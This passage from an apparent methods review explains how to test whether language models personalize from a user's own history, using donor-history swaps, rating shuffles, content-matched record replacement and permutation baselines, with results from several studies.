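Romanova and colleagues applied these donors to LaMP's old news task, in which a model assigns an article to one of 15 categories. The test set has 1,605 requests from 323 users, and each history consists of the first six items in the user's profile. They froze the language model, a small open model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained only the parts that compress the history and pass it to the model, repeating the training with three random seeds. Always answering with the most common category would score 0.476.

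| What the model received | Accuracy | Advantage of own history (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | 0.794 | | |
| Composite with matching categories | 0.784 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.8 |
| Composite | 0.782 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.9 |
| No history (trained no-history model) | 0.771 | 2.3 | 2.1 to 2.6 (range over seeds) |
| Own category labels only | 0.767 | 2.7 | 1.3 to 4.2 |
| Similar user's history | 0.758 | 3.6 | 2.1 to 5.2 |
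| No history (masked) | 0.745 | 4.8 | 3.4 to 6.3 |
| Random user's history | 0.692 | 10.1 | 8.0 to 12.3 |
| Random user's category labels only | 0.680 | 11.4 | |

The gap fell from 10.1 points to about 1 as the donors' histories became closer in content to the user's. Real users and composites fit the same pattern. When the researchers built composites with a similarity of only 0.90, the same as the similar users, the gap was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for those users. At that level of similarity, it made almost no difference whether a history came from one person or several.

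It is less clear whether the last point is real. For the composites with matching categories, an interval based only on the three seeds runs from −0.3 to 2.1 and includes zero. The gap also depends on how the evaluator builds the donor. Rebuilding the ordinary composites several times gave an average gap of 1.4 points, and building them with a different text encoder gave 1.7. The gap to similar users is not due to near-duplicates, where the requested article closely resembles one in the user's own history. That gap was 3.7 points after the researchers removed the 9.7% of requests closest to the user's history.

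The gap shrank unevenly as donors became more similar to users. The researchers sorted 646 user–donor pairs into six groups by similarity. The gap was 14.3 points in the least similar group and 2.7 in the most similar, but only 0.1 in the fourth group. There was no clear trend among the similar-user pairs alone. Extrapolating to a perfect match to estimate what identity alone contributes would therefore be guesswork.

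The six category labels alone reproduced 86% of the gap seen with full histories, mostly because a random donor's labels hurt the model's performance. The donor's labels put the model 6.6 points below the masked condition, while the user's own labels put it 2.1 points above. The model was not simply choosing the most frequent label in the history, since that rule would score only 0.436. The 86% does not measure how much of the full gap is due to topic, because the model had never seen bare labels in training and may handle them differently from articles.

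Splitting the requests by category gives further evidence that topic matters. On the 850 requests whose correct category appeared somewhere in the user's history, the history raised accuracy by 9.7 points over masking. On the other 755, it lowered accuracy by 0.7. The comparison with similar users shows the same thing from another angle:

| Whose history contained the correct category | Requests | Own history minus similar user's (points) |
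|---|---|---|
| Only the user's own | 236 | +9.6 |
| Both | 614 | +3.0 |
| Only the donor's | 183 | −4.6 |

When only the donor's history covered the right category, the model did better with the donor's history than with the user's own. This is hard to explain if the model has learned who the user is and what they prefer. But the overall average implies that the model also scored about 4 points higher with the user's own history on the remaining 572 requests, where neither history contained the category. Related topics could explain this (a history full of business news may help with an article about technology), or the model could have recognized users from its training data.

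### Why a wrong history can be worse than none

With a random donor's history, the model scored 5.3 points below the masked condition and 7.9 below the trained no-history model. In training, the history always belonged to the person making the request and its topics helped predict the answer, so the model learned to give them weight. If a stranger's history is all business news and the article is about a football club's finances, the history pushes the model toward the wrong category. With no history, it would have used only the article.

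Masking also causes some harm, since the trained no-history model beat the masked one by 2.6 points. Measured against the trained model, the 10.1-point swap gap is a 2.3-point gain from the right history plus a 7.9-point loss from the wrong one, which makes up 78% of the gap (the parts are rounded). As with the weights that Zheng and colleagues shuffled, avoiding that loss doesn't benefit Marta, because nobody gives her app a stranger's history in ordinary use.

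The 2.3-point difference is less certain than the donor comparisons because it comes from two models trained separately, while the donor tests change only the input to one trained model. When the researchers retrained a simpler model with the same seed, its accuracy fell by about one point, from 0.7445 to 0.7346. However, the model with histories did better with all three seeds, by similar amounts.

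If reliance learned in training causes the harm, a stranger's history should do less harm to a model without that training. The researchers also gave the histories as plain text to the frozen language model, without training anything. It scored 0.662 with the user's own history, 0.639 with a similar user's, 0.607 with none and 0.583 with a random user's. The order is the same, but the random history lowered the score by only 2.4 points relative to none. After the full training, an even smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 7.6 points lower with a random history than with the history masked. These results fit the explanation, although the untrained model also scored higher with the right history, so it was using it to some extent.

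The researchers also tried to check the test itself by running the swaps on the model trained without histories. The gap should be zero there because that model never learned to use a history. But when they supplied one, the model ran category labels together and produced no valid answers, so they stopped.

### Seen and unseen users

All 323 test users also appeared in the training data, because the benchmark splits the data by time, not by user. The model could therefore have learned to recognize them. To test this, Romanova and colleagues divided the users into two groups of 161 and 162 and trained on one group at a time, with three seeds each. They then tested all six models on both groups. The table shows the advantage of the user's own history in points, with 95% intervals.

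| Compared with | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Masked history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Composite with matching categories | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For unseen users, the standard test with a random donor gives a statistically clear gap of 7.9 points. But using the user's own history improved on masking it by only 0.8 points, with an interval that includes zero. The researchers did not train a separate model without history for these groups. Such a model beat masking in the main experiment, so the real benefit of history for new users may be even smaller, or negative.

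Against similar users, the advantage was 3.2 points for seen users and 0.65 for unseen ones. If these estimates were independent, the standard error of their difference would be roughly 1.5 points, so chance could account for the gap of about 2.5. The unseen result is also compatible with a benefit of up to 2.2 points, and each of these models learned from only half the users. The results therefore don't establish that most of the advantage came from recognizing people.

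A model can use a history to identify the user without using its content. For users seen in training, the swap test cannot distinguish this from actual use of the content, because accuracy drops in both cases when the history changes. The researchers also trained models that gave each user one fixed donor's history, and their accuracy was close to normal. This suggests that the content may matter little when the history serves as an identifier.

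Years earlier, Mireshghallah, Shrivastava and colleagues (2021) had deliberately built a system on this principle in *UserIdentifier*. They gave each user a fixed string of ten random tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, and put it in front of each of that user's reviews. They then trained one shared model to predict the sentiment of the reviews. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 52.5% on IMDB film reviews, which had ten possible classes, and from 68.3% to 71.3% on Yelp reviews, which had five. The string itself contains no information about the user. The model learned users' habits, perhaps how harshly they rate, from their reviews in training, and the string identified whose habits applied. Numbering the users consecutively gave smaller gains, to 50.1% and 69.5%, possibly because numbers resemble each other more than random strings do.

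Swapping the strings between users would probably lower the score, producing a swap gap even though the model has no history to read. Mireshghallah and colleagues did not run that test, but they tried the model on new users, without a string, and its advantage over an ordinary model disappeared. It scored 50.4% on IMDB, against 50.9% for the ordinary model, and 50.1% on Yelp, against 49.8%.

Using a history only as a key to identify a user is not necessarily a defect, because it does personalize the output for people whose data the developer has trained on. But it does nothing for new users, and if Marta loses interest in football, adding new articles to her history will not make the output reflect that. A developer who claims that the model uses the content of the history needs results on users who were not in the training data.

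The composite result in the table fits poorly with the idea that a user's history works as an exact key to stored answers. A composite contains none of the user's own articles, so it should fail to match, yet it lowered scores for seen users by at most a point or two. If the model does recognize people, it must do so loosely, from the general content of the history, so a close enough imitation would retrieve the same stored answers.

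### Tasks with nothing to grade

On four other LaMP tasks, the researchers found no gap worth analysing, even with random donors:

| Task and measure | Own history | Masked | Random user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 0.671 | 0.676 | 0.670 |
| Predicting a product rating (mean error, lower is better) | 0.436 | 0.447 | 0.446 |
| Writing a news headline (word overlap) | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.186 |
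| Writing a paper's title (word overlap) | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.501 |

These differences are about as large as those between random seeds, so the researchers built no closer donors for these tasks. The tasks may still contain personal information. Compressing six items into eight vectors may lose it, training may not have taught the model to use it, or word overlap may be too crude a measure to detect it. Giving the untrained model the histories as text did not settle the question, because they made its answers worse on both tasks tried, mostly by disrupting the format.

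Movie tagging, which has replaced news categorization in the benchmark, gave a different pattern. On 692 requests from unseen users, the model scored 0.500 with the user's own history, 0.501 with a similar user's, 0.503 with a composite and 0.496 with a random user's. With the history masked, it scored 0.451. Having a history raised the score by about five points, but whose history it was made almost no difference. This was a pilot with one seed and no model trained without histories, so the five-point gap may only reflect disruption from masking. The similar users and composites were also extremely close to the original users (similarity of 0.977 and 0.994), which leaves little room for a difference.

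The main findings come from one retired task, models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, and histories of six items. A larger model given hundreds of Marta's articles might learn things about her that no donor shares. There are also only about five test requests per user, too few to show which people benefit.

### Other designs and conflicting results

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, matched the donor to the request instead of to the user. They put one past item in the prompt, either from the user's own profile or from a pool of other people's items, and chose it either at random or for its similarity to the request. They trained a separate copy of a small model (250 million parameters) for each of the four combinations. Because each copy was trained and tested on the same kind of history, the experiment compares how much each kind helps, without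 the disruption that a wrong history could cause in a model not trained on such histories.

Relevant items from other people improved movie tagging and the writing of paper titles, but lowered performance on the other four tasks. Relevant items from the user's own profile did best on almost all of the tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that personal information matters more than similarity to the request, but their control for topic was weaker than it looks. To keep the comparison fair, they made the pool the same size as an average profile, but they drew it from all users. A football fan's profile may hold thirty football articles, while a pool of that size drawn from all users may hold two or three. The best match from the user's own profile was therefore probably also closer in topic.

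Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, took more care over what to match. Their system selects records from a user's history for a frozen model with 9 billion parameters. For the control, they replaced these with other users' records that were similar in content, relevance to the request, length and, where available, date. They did not match on what the user had done, such as the rating given or the headline written. That avoids the risk of matching away the very preferences under test. They measured how much a history raised the log-probability of the user's actual answer, per token, over having no history:

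| History supplied | Gain over no history |
|---|---|
| User's own | 0.041 |
| Content-matched records from other users | 0.024 |
| Random other user's | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 |

When Liu and colleagues replaced users' records with content-matched records from strangers, about 59% of the gain remained. The other 41% or so is better evidence of a personal effect than a random swap could provide, because the matched records differed little from the originals on the matching variables. However, this comparison covers only the 87.5% of records that had a match. The selection method was also trained to favour records that do better than other users' replacements, so part of the advantage of the user's own records is built in. On an index combining the scores of all six tasks, the content-matched records came within 1% of the user's own. Liu and colleagues say they are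 estimating the effect of replacing records, not the causal effect of a preference.

In these two experiments, as in the news experiment, donors closer in content generally reduced performance less. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025), in *PRIME*, found the opposite. Their model predicts which reply changed a poster's mind on the Reddit forum Change My View, using a summary of the poster's past and a set of user-specific weights. They replaced both with those of another poster, at four levels of similarity. Every swap lowered the score, most of all with the most similar posters and less with dissimilar ones.

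Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similar author's weights strongly affect the model's answer but carry the wrong preferences, whereas a dissimilar author's weights hardly affect it, so the model relies on general knowledge. If they are right, this is stronger evidence of learned preferences than anything in the news experiment, because people who write about the same things may be persuaded by different arguments. But they did not test this explanation, and the experiment had only 41 authors and 133 requests. Running each condition ten times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but does not make up for the small number of authors.

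They also report that the model still beat the non-personalized baseline when given a dissimilar author's context, and they attribute this to its step-by-step reasoning. There are two more ordinary explanations. The donor's weights were trained on the same task, so they could help with anyone's requests. The researchers had also kept only requests that two small models usually got wrong without a history, and almost any change to those models is likely to raise the score on such requests.

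*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 5,648 real shopping sessions, provides the strongest result in favour of personal histories. A model sees a search query and the products a shopper viewed, and must work out which one the shopper bought. Because models might have memorized which products go with which queries, the researchers tested them on 500 sessions with no history, with another user's history of the same length, and with the shopper's own. The scores show how often the model preferred the purchased product to another the shopper had viewed, so guessing would give 50%.

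| Model | Own history | No history | Donor's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 70.8% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 69.1% | 68.5% |

The wrong history lowered these models' scores by 0.6 to 2.7 points, and the right one raised them by 10 to 12. Nearly all of the swap gap came from the benefit of the right history, whereas in the news experiment most of it came from the harm of the wrong one. Nobody had trained these general-purpose models to depend on a shopper's history, which also makes masking a fair baseline here and makes it unlikely that the models were using the history as a key learned in training on these users.

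The test does not establish that the models inferred preferences, because the donors' histories matched the shoppers' only in length. The benchmark fills a shopper's history first with records from the query's product category, so someone searching for a moisturizer would have a history of skin-care products, while a random donor's might be mostly toys. Testing with a donor who also buys skin care would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the shopper's usual brands and prices, and how much comes from seeing anyone's recent skin-care purchases.

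The size of the gain also depends heavily on the measure. When the models had to rank the purchased product first among about 14, starting from the shopper's vague first query, GPT-5.2 succeeded 23.8% of the time without a history and 25.6% with one. In a separate test of this kind, shuffling the histories lowered DeepSeek-R1 from 24.2% to 21.9% and Qwen3 from 22.7% to 20.5%. A history may help a model reject poor alternatives but do little to help it choose among the last two or three.

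## Changing parts of one user's history

Giving Marta's app a stranger's history changes the articles, the ratings and the writing at once. Even a closely matched donor may differ from her in ways nobody measured. An evaluator can avoid many of these differences by keeping Marta's own history and changing one part of it, such as which rating goes with which article.

### Shuffling the ratings among the items

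Suppose that Marta has rated 24 articles. The evaluator keeps the articles in the same order, with the same descriptions, and deals her 24 ratings out to them again at random. The model still sees what she read, how much she read and how many ones, twos and fives she gave. It no longer sees which article earned which rating. In symbols, a history of items iⱼ with attributes xⱼ and ratings yⱼ changes as follows:

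(iⱼ, xⱼ, yⱼ) becomes (iⱼ, xⱼ, y_π(j)), where π is a random permutation of the positions

Gupta measures the effect as the prediction error with shuffled ratings minus the error with the true ones, averaged over users. A positive value means the correct pairing helped.

Gupta's small algebraic model shows that the gain from predicting a user's average rating survives the shuffle. Each rating is 3 + a + bx, where a = ±1 is the user's generosity, b = ±½ is their taste for a feature, and x = ±1 indicates whether the item has it. Always predicting 3 leaves an error of a + bx. Its square is a² + b² + 2abx, and the last term averages to zero over a balanced set of items, so the mean squared error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Predicting the user's average, 3 + a, leaves an error of only bx, which cuts the mean squared error by 80% to 0.25, although this predictor still ranks items at chance. Shuffling the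 ratings does not change their average, so the predictions stay the same and the shuffle effect is zero.

A predictor that does learn from the pairing can lose more than it gained. Take a user with a = 1 and b = ½ who has rated four items, two with the feature (4.5 each) and two without (3.5 each). A predictor that fits both the average and the effect of the feature makes no error. There are six distinct ways to deal out these four ratings:

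- One is the true assignment, with a squared error of 0.
- Four give each pair of items one high and one low rating. The feature then seems not to matter, and the squared error is 0.25.
- One reverses the ratings, so the predictor concludes that the user dislikes what she likes, and the squared error is 1.

The average is (0 + 4 × 0.25 + 1)/6, or about 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the pairing. The shuffle effect therefore includes harm from false information as well as the loss of true information. Similarly, using a stranger's history can give worse results than using no history.

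### The audit on coats and films

Gupta ran the shuffle on 400 users, 200 from each of two public datasets, with 6,160 ratings to predict. In Coat, people rated 24 coats they had picked themselves and 16 that the experimenters had picked at random. For MovieLens, Gupta drew both the 24 past ratings and the 16 ratings to predict from films each person had chosen to rate. The models received anonymous item numbers with the coats' attributes or the films' genres, but no titles or reviews.

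Three models served as readers, which predicted a user's new ratings from a history. Two were language models, Qwen3-4B with 4 billion parameters and Phi-4 with 14 billion. The third was a ridge regression, a linear formula fitted to one user's 24 ratings with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small. For Coat, Gupta also tested Mem0, an open-source tool that turns a history into short written memories. Qwen wrote the memories and both language models received all of them, so retrieval errors could not affect the result.

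He published the prompts, the data splits and ten planned comparisons before running the models on these users. The table shows all ten as differences in mean absolute error, in rating points. Because there are ten tests, the intervals are 99.5% instead of the usual 95%.

| Comparison | Reader | Coat | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled ratings minus true ratings | Qwen | 0.144 (0.072 to 0.215) | 0.020 (−0.022 to 0.062) |
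| Shuffled ratings minus true ratings | Phi | 0.205 (0.119 to 0.295) | 0.029 (−0.011 to 0.069) |
| Mem0 memories minus full history | Qwen | 0.084 (0.012 to 0.160) | not tested |
| Mem0 memories minus full history | Phi | 0.149 (0.072 to 0.229) | not tested |
| Language model minus ridge regression, both with full history | Qwen | 0.160 (0.095 to 0.225) | 0.091 (0.049 to 0.135) |
| Language model minus ridge regression, both with full history | Phi | −0.004 (−0.067 to 0.059) | 0.076 (0.038 to 0.117) |

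On Coat, both language models clearly used the pairing of coats with ratings. Rating level and prompt length cannot explain the effect, because both conditions had the same ratings and the same number of tokens. The shuffle also removed the models' ability to rank. Phi put two differently rated coats in the right order 59.9% of the time with the true history and Qwen 55.0%, but both fell to just under 50% with the shuffled history.

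The MovieLens effects are too small to distinguish from zero. This does not show that the language models ignored the pairing, because shuffling had little effect on the ridge regression either. It raised the regression's error by 0.019 on MovieLens, compared with 0.215 on Coat. Genres alone may be poor predictors of which films a person will like. The average effect can also be near zero if the pairing helps some users and hurts others.

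The shuffle also changed only about 16 of the 24 ratings on average, because people repeat ratings and a 4 often replaced another 4. Gupta drew only one shuffle per user. A control that changed every rating might have had a larger effect.

### Using the pairing and still doing worse than an average

The errors behind these differences show how little a positive shuffle effect says about usefulness.

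| Prediction method | Coat | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no history | 1.694 | 1.029 |
| Qwen, full history | 1.074 | 0.937 |
| Qwen, shuffled ratings | 1.218 | 0.957 |
| Qwen, Mem0 memories | 1.158 | |
| Phi, no history | 1.236 | 0.986 |
| Phi, full history | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| Phi, shuffled ratings | 1.115 | 0.950 |
| Phi, Mem0 memories | 1.059 | |
| Ridge regression, full history | 0.914 | 0.845 |
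| Ridge regression, shuffled ratings | 1.129 | 0.865 |
| User's mean rating for every item | 0.991 | 0.839 |
| User's median rating for every item | 0.923 | 0.817 |

Qwen did 0.144 points worse on Coat when the pairing was wrong, but even with the correct pairing it was less accurate than repeating the user's mean rating, which needs no pairing. Phi did better but beat the median by only 0.013. On MovieLens, the median beat every method, including the ridge regression. As with the shuffled weights in video recommenders, a model can depend on information that doesn't improve its predictions.

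Most of the shuffle effect for the ridge regression on Coat came from the false pairing making its predictions worse than the mean-rating rule. Its error was 0.077 below that rule's error with the true pairing and 0.138 above it with a false one. An evaluator who reports a shuffle effect should therefore report the mean and median baselines beside it.

The comparison also depends on the measure. The median does well on absolute error partly because it is the single guess that minimizes absolute error on the user's past ratings. On MovieLens, the ridge regression had a lower root mean squared error than the median (1.042 against 1.127). It also ordered 55.8% of pairs correctly, while the median can't order any because it predicts the same rating for every item.

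Mem0's memories lowered the error compared with no history, from 1.694 to 1.158 for Qwen and from 1.236 to 1.059 for Phi. But both models had lower errors with the raw history from which Qwen had written the memories, and with the memories both had higher errors than the mean-rating rule. A developer who compared the memories only with no history would miss both problems. The memories did keep some information about individual items, since Phi still ordered 56.2% of pairs correctly. Gupta could not tell whether the loss of accuracy came from omissions, wrong inferences or the format of the memories. The comparison with no history is also uncertain, because the models sometimes gave unusable answers, which he scored as predictions of 3.

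### Item quality that everyone agrees on

A positive shuffle effect can also come from preferences that nearly everyone shares. If most people like coats with a hood, most users' histories pair hoods with high ratings. Shuffling destroys that pattern and raises the error, even if the model has learned nothing specific to the user.

This could account for much of the language models' performance on Coat. Gupta fitted a formula to coat attributes and 60 other people's ratings. With no information about the user, it ordered 56.9% of pairs correctly, more than Qwen did with the user's full history and only 3 points less than Phi. The histories do seem to contain information specific to each user, since adding a correction fitted to each user's own 24 ratings raised the figure to 66.1%. It is unclear whether the language models picked up this information or only the preferences that users share.

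Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?*, controlled for item quality by comparing users instead of items. They had found that a user's average rating, or an item's, predicted Amazon ratings about as well as the language-model methods of the time. Their benchmark, PerRecBench, groups two to four users who bought the same item within a short period, each with more than 20 earlier purchases. The model must rank the users by how much they liked the item relative to their own average rating. If Marta and Ben both gave it 4 stars, but Marta averages 4.6 and Ben averages 3.1, Ben should rank higher. Knowing that the item is good does not help the model rank them, because they all rated the same item.

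Tan and colleagues tested 19 models, none newer than early 2025, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. The models' average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. Without ties, a score of 0.18 means ordering about 59% of pairs correctly. Rating error correlated only weakly with Kendall's tau.

Subtracting each user's average rating does not remove every difference in how people use a scale. When everyone likes an item, a person who uses the whole scale will usually rate it further above their average than a person who gives almost everything 3 or 4. An evaluator could still combine the two methods by shuffling each user's past ratings and measuring the drop in PerRecBench's score. Shared item quality would be a poor explanation for that drop.

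### Keeping the ratings and changing the reviews

Many histories contain text as well as ratings, and an evaluator can alter the text instead of the ratings. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, gave language models a person's ratings of five films and asked them to predict the person's rating of a sixth. Adding the person's own reviews to the five ratings improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings for all eight models they tried, and the same held for books and recipes. As a control, they kept the person's ratings but replaced the person's reviews with unrelated reviews by other people. The two models they tested this way did worse than with the ratings alone.

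The result supports their conclusion that the models use the reviews, but it is weaker evidence that the models learned the person's taste. A misplaced review has the wrong author, but it also discusses the wrong film and may praise something the person rated 2 out of 10. Any of these mismatches could make a model perform worse. A better control would attach another person's review of the same film, with the same rating, so that only the reviewer's reasons changed.

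### Replacing one record at a time

Histories of headlines or paper titles contain no ratings to shuffle, but an evaluator can replace individual records with the content-matched ones that Liu and colleagues took from other users. Their system, ENOUGH, builds a profile one record at a time and stops when adding another record no longer seems worth the extra length. To train it, they needed a score for how personal each record is.

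Let S be the selected profile, S₋ᵣ the same profile without record r, and ℓ the average log-probability per token that a frozen language model gives to the user's actual answer. The user's own record contributes

Δᵣ = ℓ(S) − ℓ(S₋ᵣ)

and a replacement k contributes

Δᵣₖ = ℓ(S with record r replaced by k) − ℓ(S₋ᵣ).

With K replacements (three in their experiments), the specificity of the record is

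ρᵣ = max(0, Δᵣ) − (1/K) Σₖ max(0, Δᵣₖ).

The score ρᵣ is the benefit of the user's own record minus the average benefit of similar records from strangers, with harm counted as zero. The specificity of the whole profile is the average of ρᵣ over its records, or zero if the model does no better with the profile than without it.

Counting harm as zero keeps a harmful replacement from inflating the specificity. Suppose Marta's own record adds 0.03 and the three replacements add 0.02, 0.01 and −0.06. The specificity is 0.03 − (0.02 + 0.01 + 0)/3 = 0.02. If the −0.06 were counted in full, the replacements would average −0.01 and the specificity would be 0.04. Half of that would come from one stranger's record making the model worse, which doesn't benefit Marta.

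A personal record can have low specificity if other records carry the same information. If five other records already show that Marta likes tactical analysis, removing the sixth changes little, so both terms of the formula are near zero. Romanova and colleagues saw signs of this redundancy in their news experiment. Replacing one or two of a user's six articles changed accuracy by at most 0.52 points, even when the new articles came from a random user, while replacing all six lowered it by 10.1 points.

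### Checking that the replacements match

Replacing records only controls for topic, length and relevance if the replacements really do resemble the originals. Medical researchers check this with the standardized mean difference, the gap between two group means in units of their pooled standard deviation:

(mean₁ − mean₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

If Marta's records average 400 words and the replacements 392, and both have a standard deviation of 200, the standardized difference is 8/200 = 0.04. In a significance test, the same 8-word gap would not be significant in a small sample but would be in a very large one. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* points out that the standardized difference does not depend on sample size. It also lets researchers compare variables with different units.

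A common rule treats an absolute difference below 0.1 as negligible. *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data*, a study of a suspected drug side effect, counted a comparison as failed if any variable had a difference of 0.1 or more after matching. Checking each variable is sensible because the average difference can be small even when one variable is poorly matched.

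Liu and colleagues report a mean absolute difference of 0.040, well under the limit. They found three acceptable replacements for 87.5% of the selected records and excluded 8.1% because the candidates were too different. Their results therefore exclude records with no close counterpart, which may well be the most personal ones. If Marta is the only user who saves articles about goalkeeping drills, those articles have no replacement and are left out of the test. Balance on the measured variables also doesn't show balance on unmeasured ones, such as style.

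### The six interventions and one unexplained result

Liu and colleagues also tried an action shuffle and an owner permutation. The table lists both alongside the four kinds of history already compared. As before, the gain is the rise in log-probability per token compared with no history, and the quality index combines all six tasks.

| Profile supplied | Quality index | Gain | Standardized difference |
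|---|---|---|---|
| User's own | 100.0 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Content-matched records from others | 99.1 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Action shuffle | 98.7 | 0.018 | 0.039 |
| Owner permutation | 98.6 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Random other user's records | 98.5 | 0.012 | 0.180 |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 | 0.191 |

The last two rows fail the 0.1 rule, so they change both the owner and the content. The gains have no confidence intervals, so small differences between rows may be noise.

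An action shuffle is the text counterpart of Gupta's rating shuffle. It breaks the link between each past situation, such as an article, and what the user did there, such as the headline they wrote. About 44% of the gain survived, less than with intact records from strangers. The gain could have fallen because shuffled headlines are bad evidence about the user, or because they are bad examples of the task, since a headline about an election makes no sense above a football report. Shuffled ratings don't create this mismatch, because any coat could plausibly get any rating from 1 to 5. The result therefore doesn't establish that the link between situation and action carries most of the personal information. The shuffle doesn't apply to the tweet-rewriting task, where the history holds only the user's tweets with no situations attached.

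In owner permutation, Liu and colleagues reassign the ownership labels while "keeping record contents fixed" to check whether their matching procedure can create an apparent personal effect by itself. The prompt contains the task, the situation, the user's action and sometimes a date, but no owner. If a frozen model receives the same records in the same order, its prompt is unchanged and it must give the answer the same probability. The gain should therefore have stayed at 0.041, but it fell to 0.011, about the same as with a random stranger's records. Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

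Perhaps the labels decided which records the system selected, so that changing a label put someone else's records into the prompt. The standardized difference supports this, because it rose to 0.044, about the level of the content-matched strangers, when unchanged records should have kept it at 0.002. But then the gain should have been near the strangers' 0.024. Randomly exchanging the user's records with matched ones would not explain the gain either, since that should produce a gain between 0.024 and 0.041. Without an explanation, this row cannot serve as a negative control, and if the cause is an error in shared code, the other rows may be wrong too.

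A cleaner version would leave the prompts and the computed gains unchanged. The evaluator would randomly pick one record in each matched set to label as the user's own, then recalculate the specificity. Over many repetitions, the specificity should average zero.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it breaks | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating shuffle | Items, their attributes and order, history length, set of ratings | Which item received which rating | Rating level; topics in the history |
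| Other people's reviews with the user's own ratings | Items and ratings | The review's author, and its fit with the film and the rating | Rating level; a benefit from having any review text |
| Content-matched record replacement | The other records; approximately, the topic, relevance, length and date of the replaced one | Whose record it is | Topic; the value of any similar example |
| Action shuffle | The user's past situations and past actions | Which action belonged to which situation | Topic; the user's vocabulary |
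| Owner permutation, done in the analysis | Every prompt and every computed gain | Which record counts as the user's own | A personal effect created by the matching procedure |
| Ranking users on one shared item | The item | The advantage of knowing which items are good | Shared item quality; average rating level |

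## Computing a permutation baseline and its uncertainty

A swap gap of two points may mean that the model responds to whose history it gets, or that one shuffle happened to pair users with unhelpful histories. An evaluator can distinguish these by reassigning the histories at random many times and recording the average score each time. These scores form the permutation baseline. If the true assignment scores higher than nearly all the random ones, chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

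### The null hypothesis and the algorithm

The evaluator first sorts users into strata, groups within which histories may be swapped between users. A stratum could include all users, or only football readers with histories of similar length. The null hypothesis is that, within a stratum, a user's test items are independent of which history is paired with them. If so, the true assignment of histories to users is statistically interchangeable with any other assignment that swaps histories only within strata.

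Let Mᵢⱼ be the model's average score on user i's requests when it reads user j's history. An assignment π, which gives user i the history of user π(i), has the score

T(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢ,π(i)

The test then runs as follows:

1. Freeze the model and fix the strata before looking at any scores.
2. Compute T for the true assignment.
3. Shuffle the histories within each stratum B times, letting users keep their own when chance gives it to them, and compute T each time.
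4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the true assignment. If there are b of them, p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

Many researchers report b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1), so their p-value can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. At a threshold α, the false positive rate is (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5%, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%.

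For the 1,605 news-categorization requests from 323 users, rerunning the model for each of 999 shuffles would take about 1.6 million predictions. Scoring every request once with every history takes about 518,000, and each shuffle then only requires looking up scores in a table. Shuffling within strata reduces the number further, because each request only needs to be scored with histories from the user's own group.

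A small p-value shows only that histories and test items are related within the strata. A shared topic or a memorized user key can also produce that relationship.

### An exact example

Suppose Marta, Ben, Chloe and David each have a set of test requests, and the model answers each set four times, once with each person's history.

| Requests from | Marta's history | Ben's history | Chloe's history | David's history |
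|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Chloe | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| David | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The diagonal averages 0.7375 and the other twelve cells average 0.629, so the swap gap is 0.108. Four histories can be assigned to four users in 24 ways. The true assignment scores higher than the other 23. The best of those, at 0.7125, swaps only Ben's and Chloe's histories. With b = 0 and B = 23, p = 1/24, or about 0.042, which is the smallest p-value this test can give with four users.

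Now suppose that Marta and Ben read about the same topics, and so do Chloe and David. To control for topic, the evaluator allows swaps only within these pairs. Four assignments remain:

| Assignment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone has their own history | 0.7375 |
| Chloe and David exchange | 0.7000 |
| Marta and Ben exchange | 0.6875 |
| Both pairs exchange | 0.6500 |

The true assignment still ranks first, and the gap is still 0.0875, but p is now 1/4. Matching makes the comparison fairer but leaves too few alternative assignments to rule out chance. Strata of sizes n₁, n₂, … allow n₁! × n₂! × … assignments. Ten users in five pairs have 32, for a smallest possible p of 0.031, while the same ten in two groups of five have 14,400. Large audits don't have this problem. Zheng and colleagues exchanged weights only between users in the same tenth of the activity ranking, and even their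 smallest video dataset has about 410 users in each tenth.

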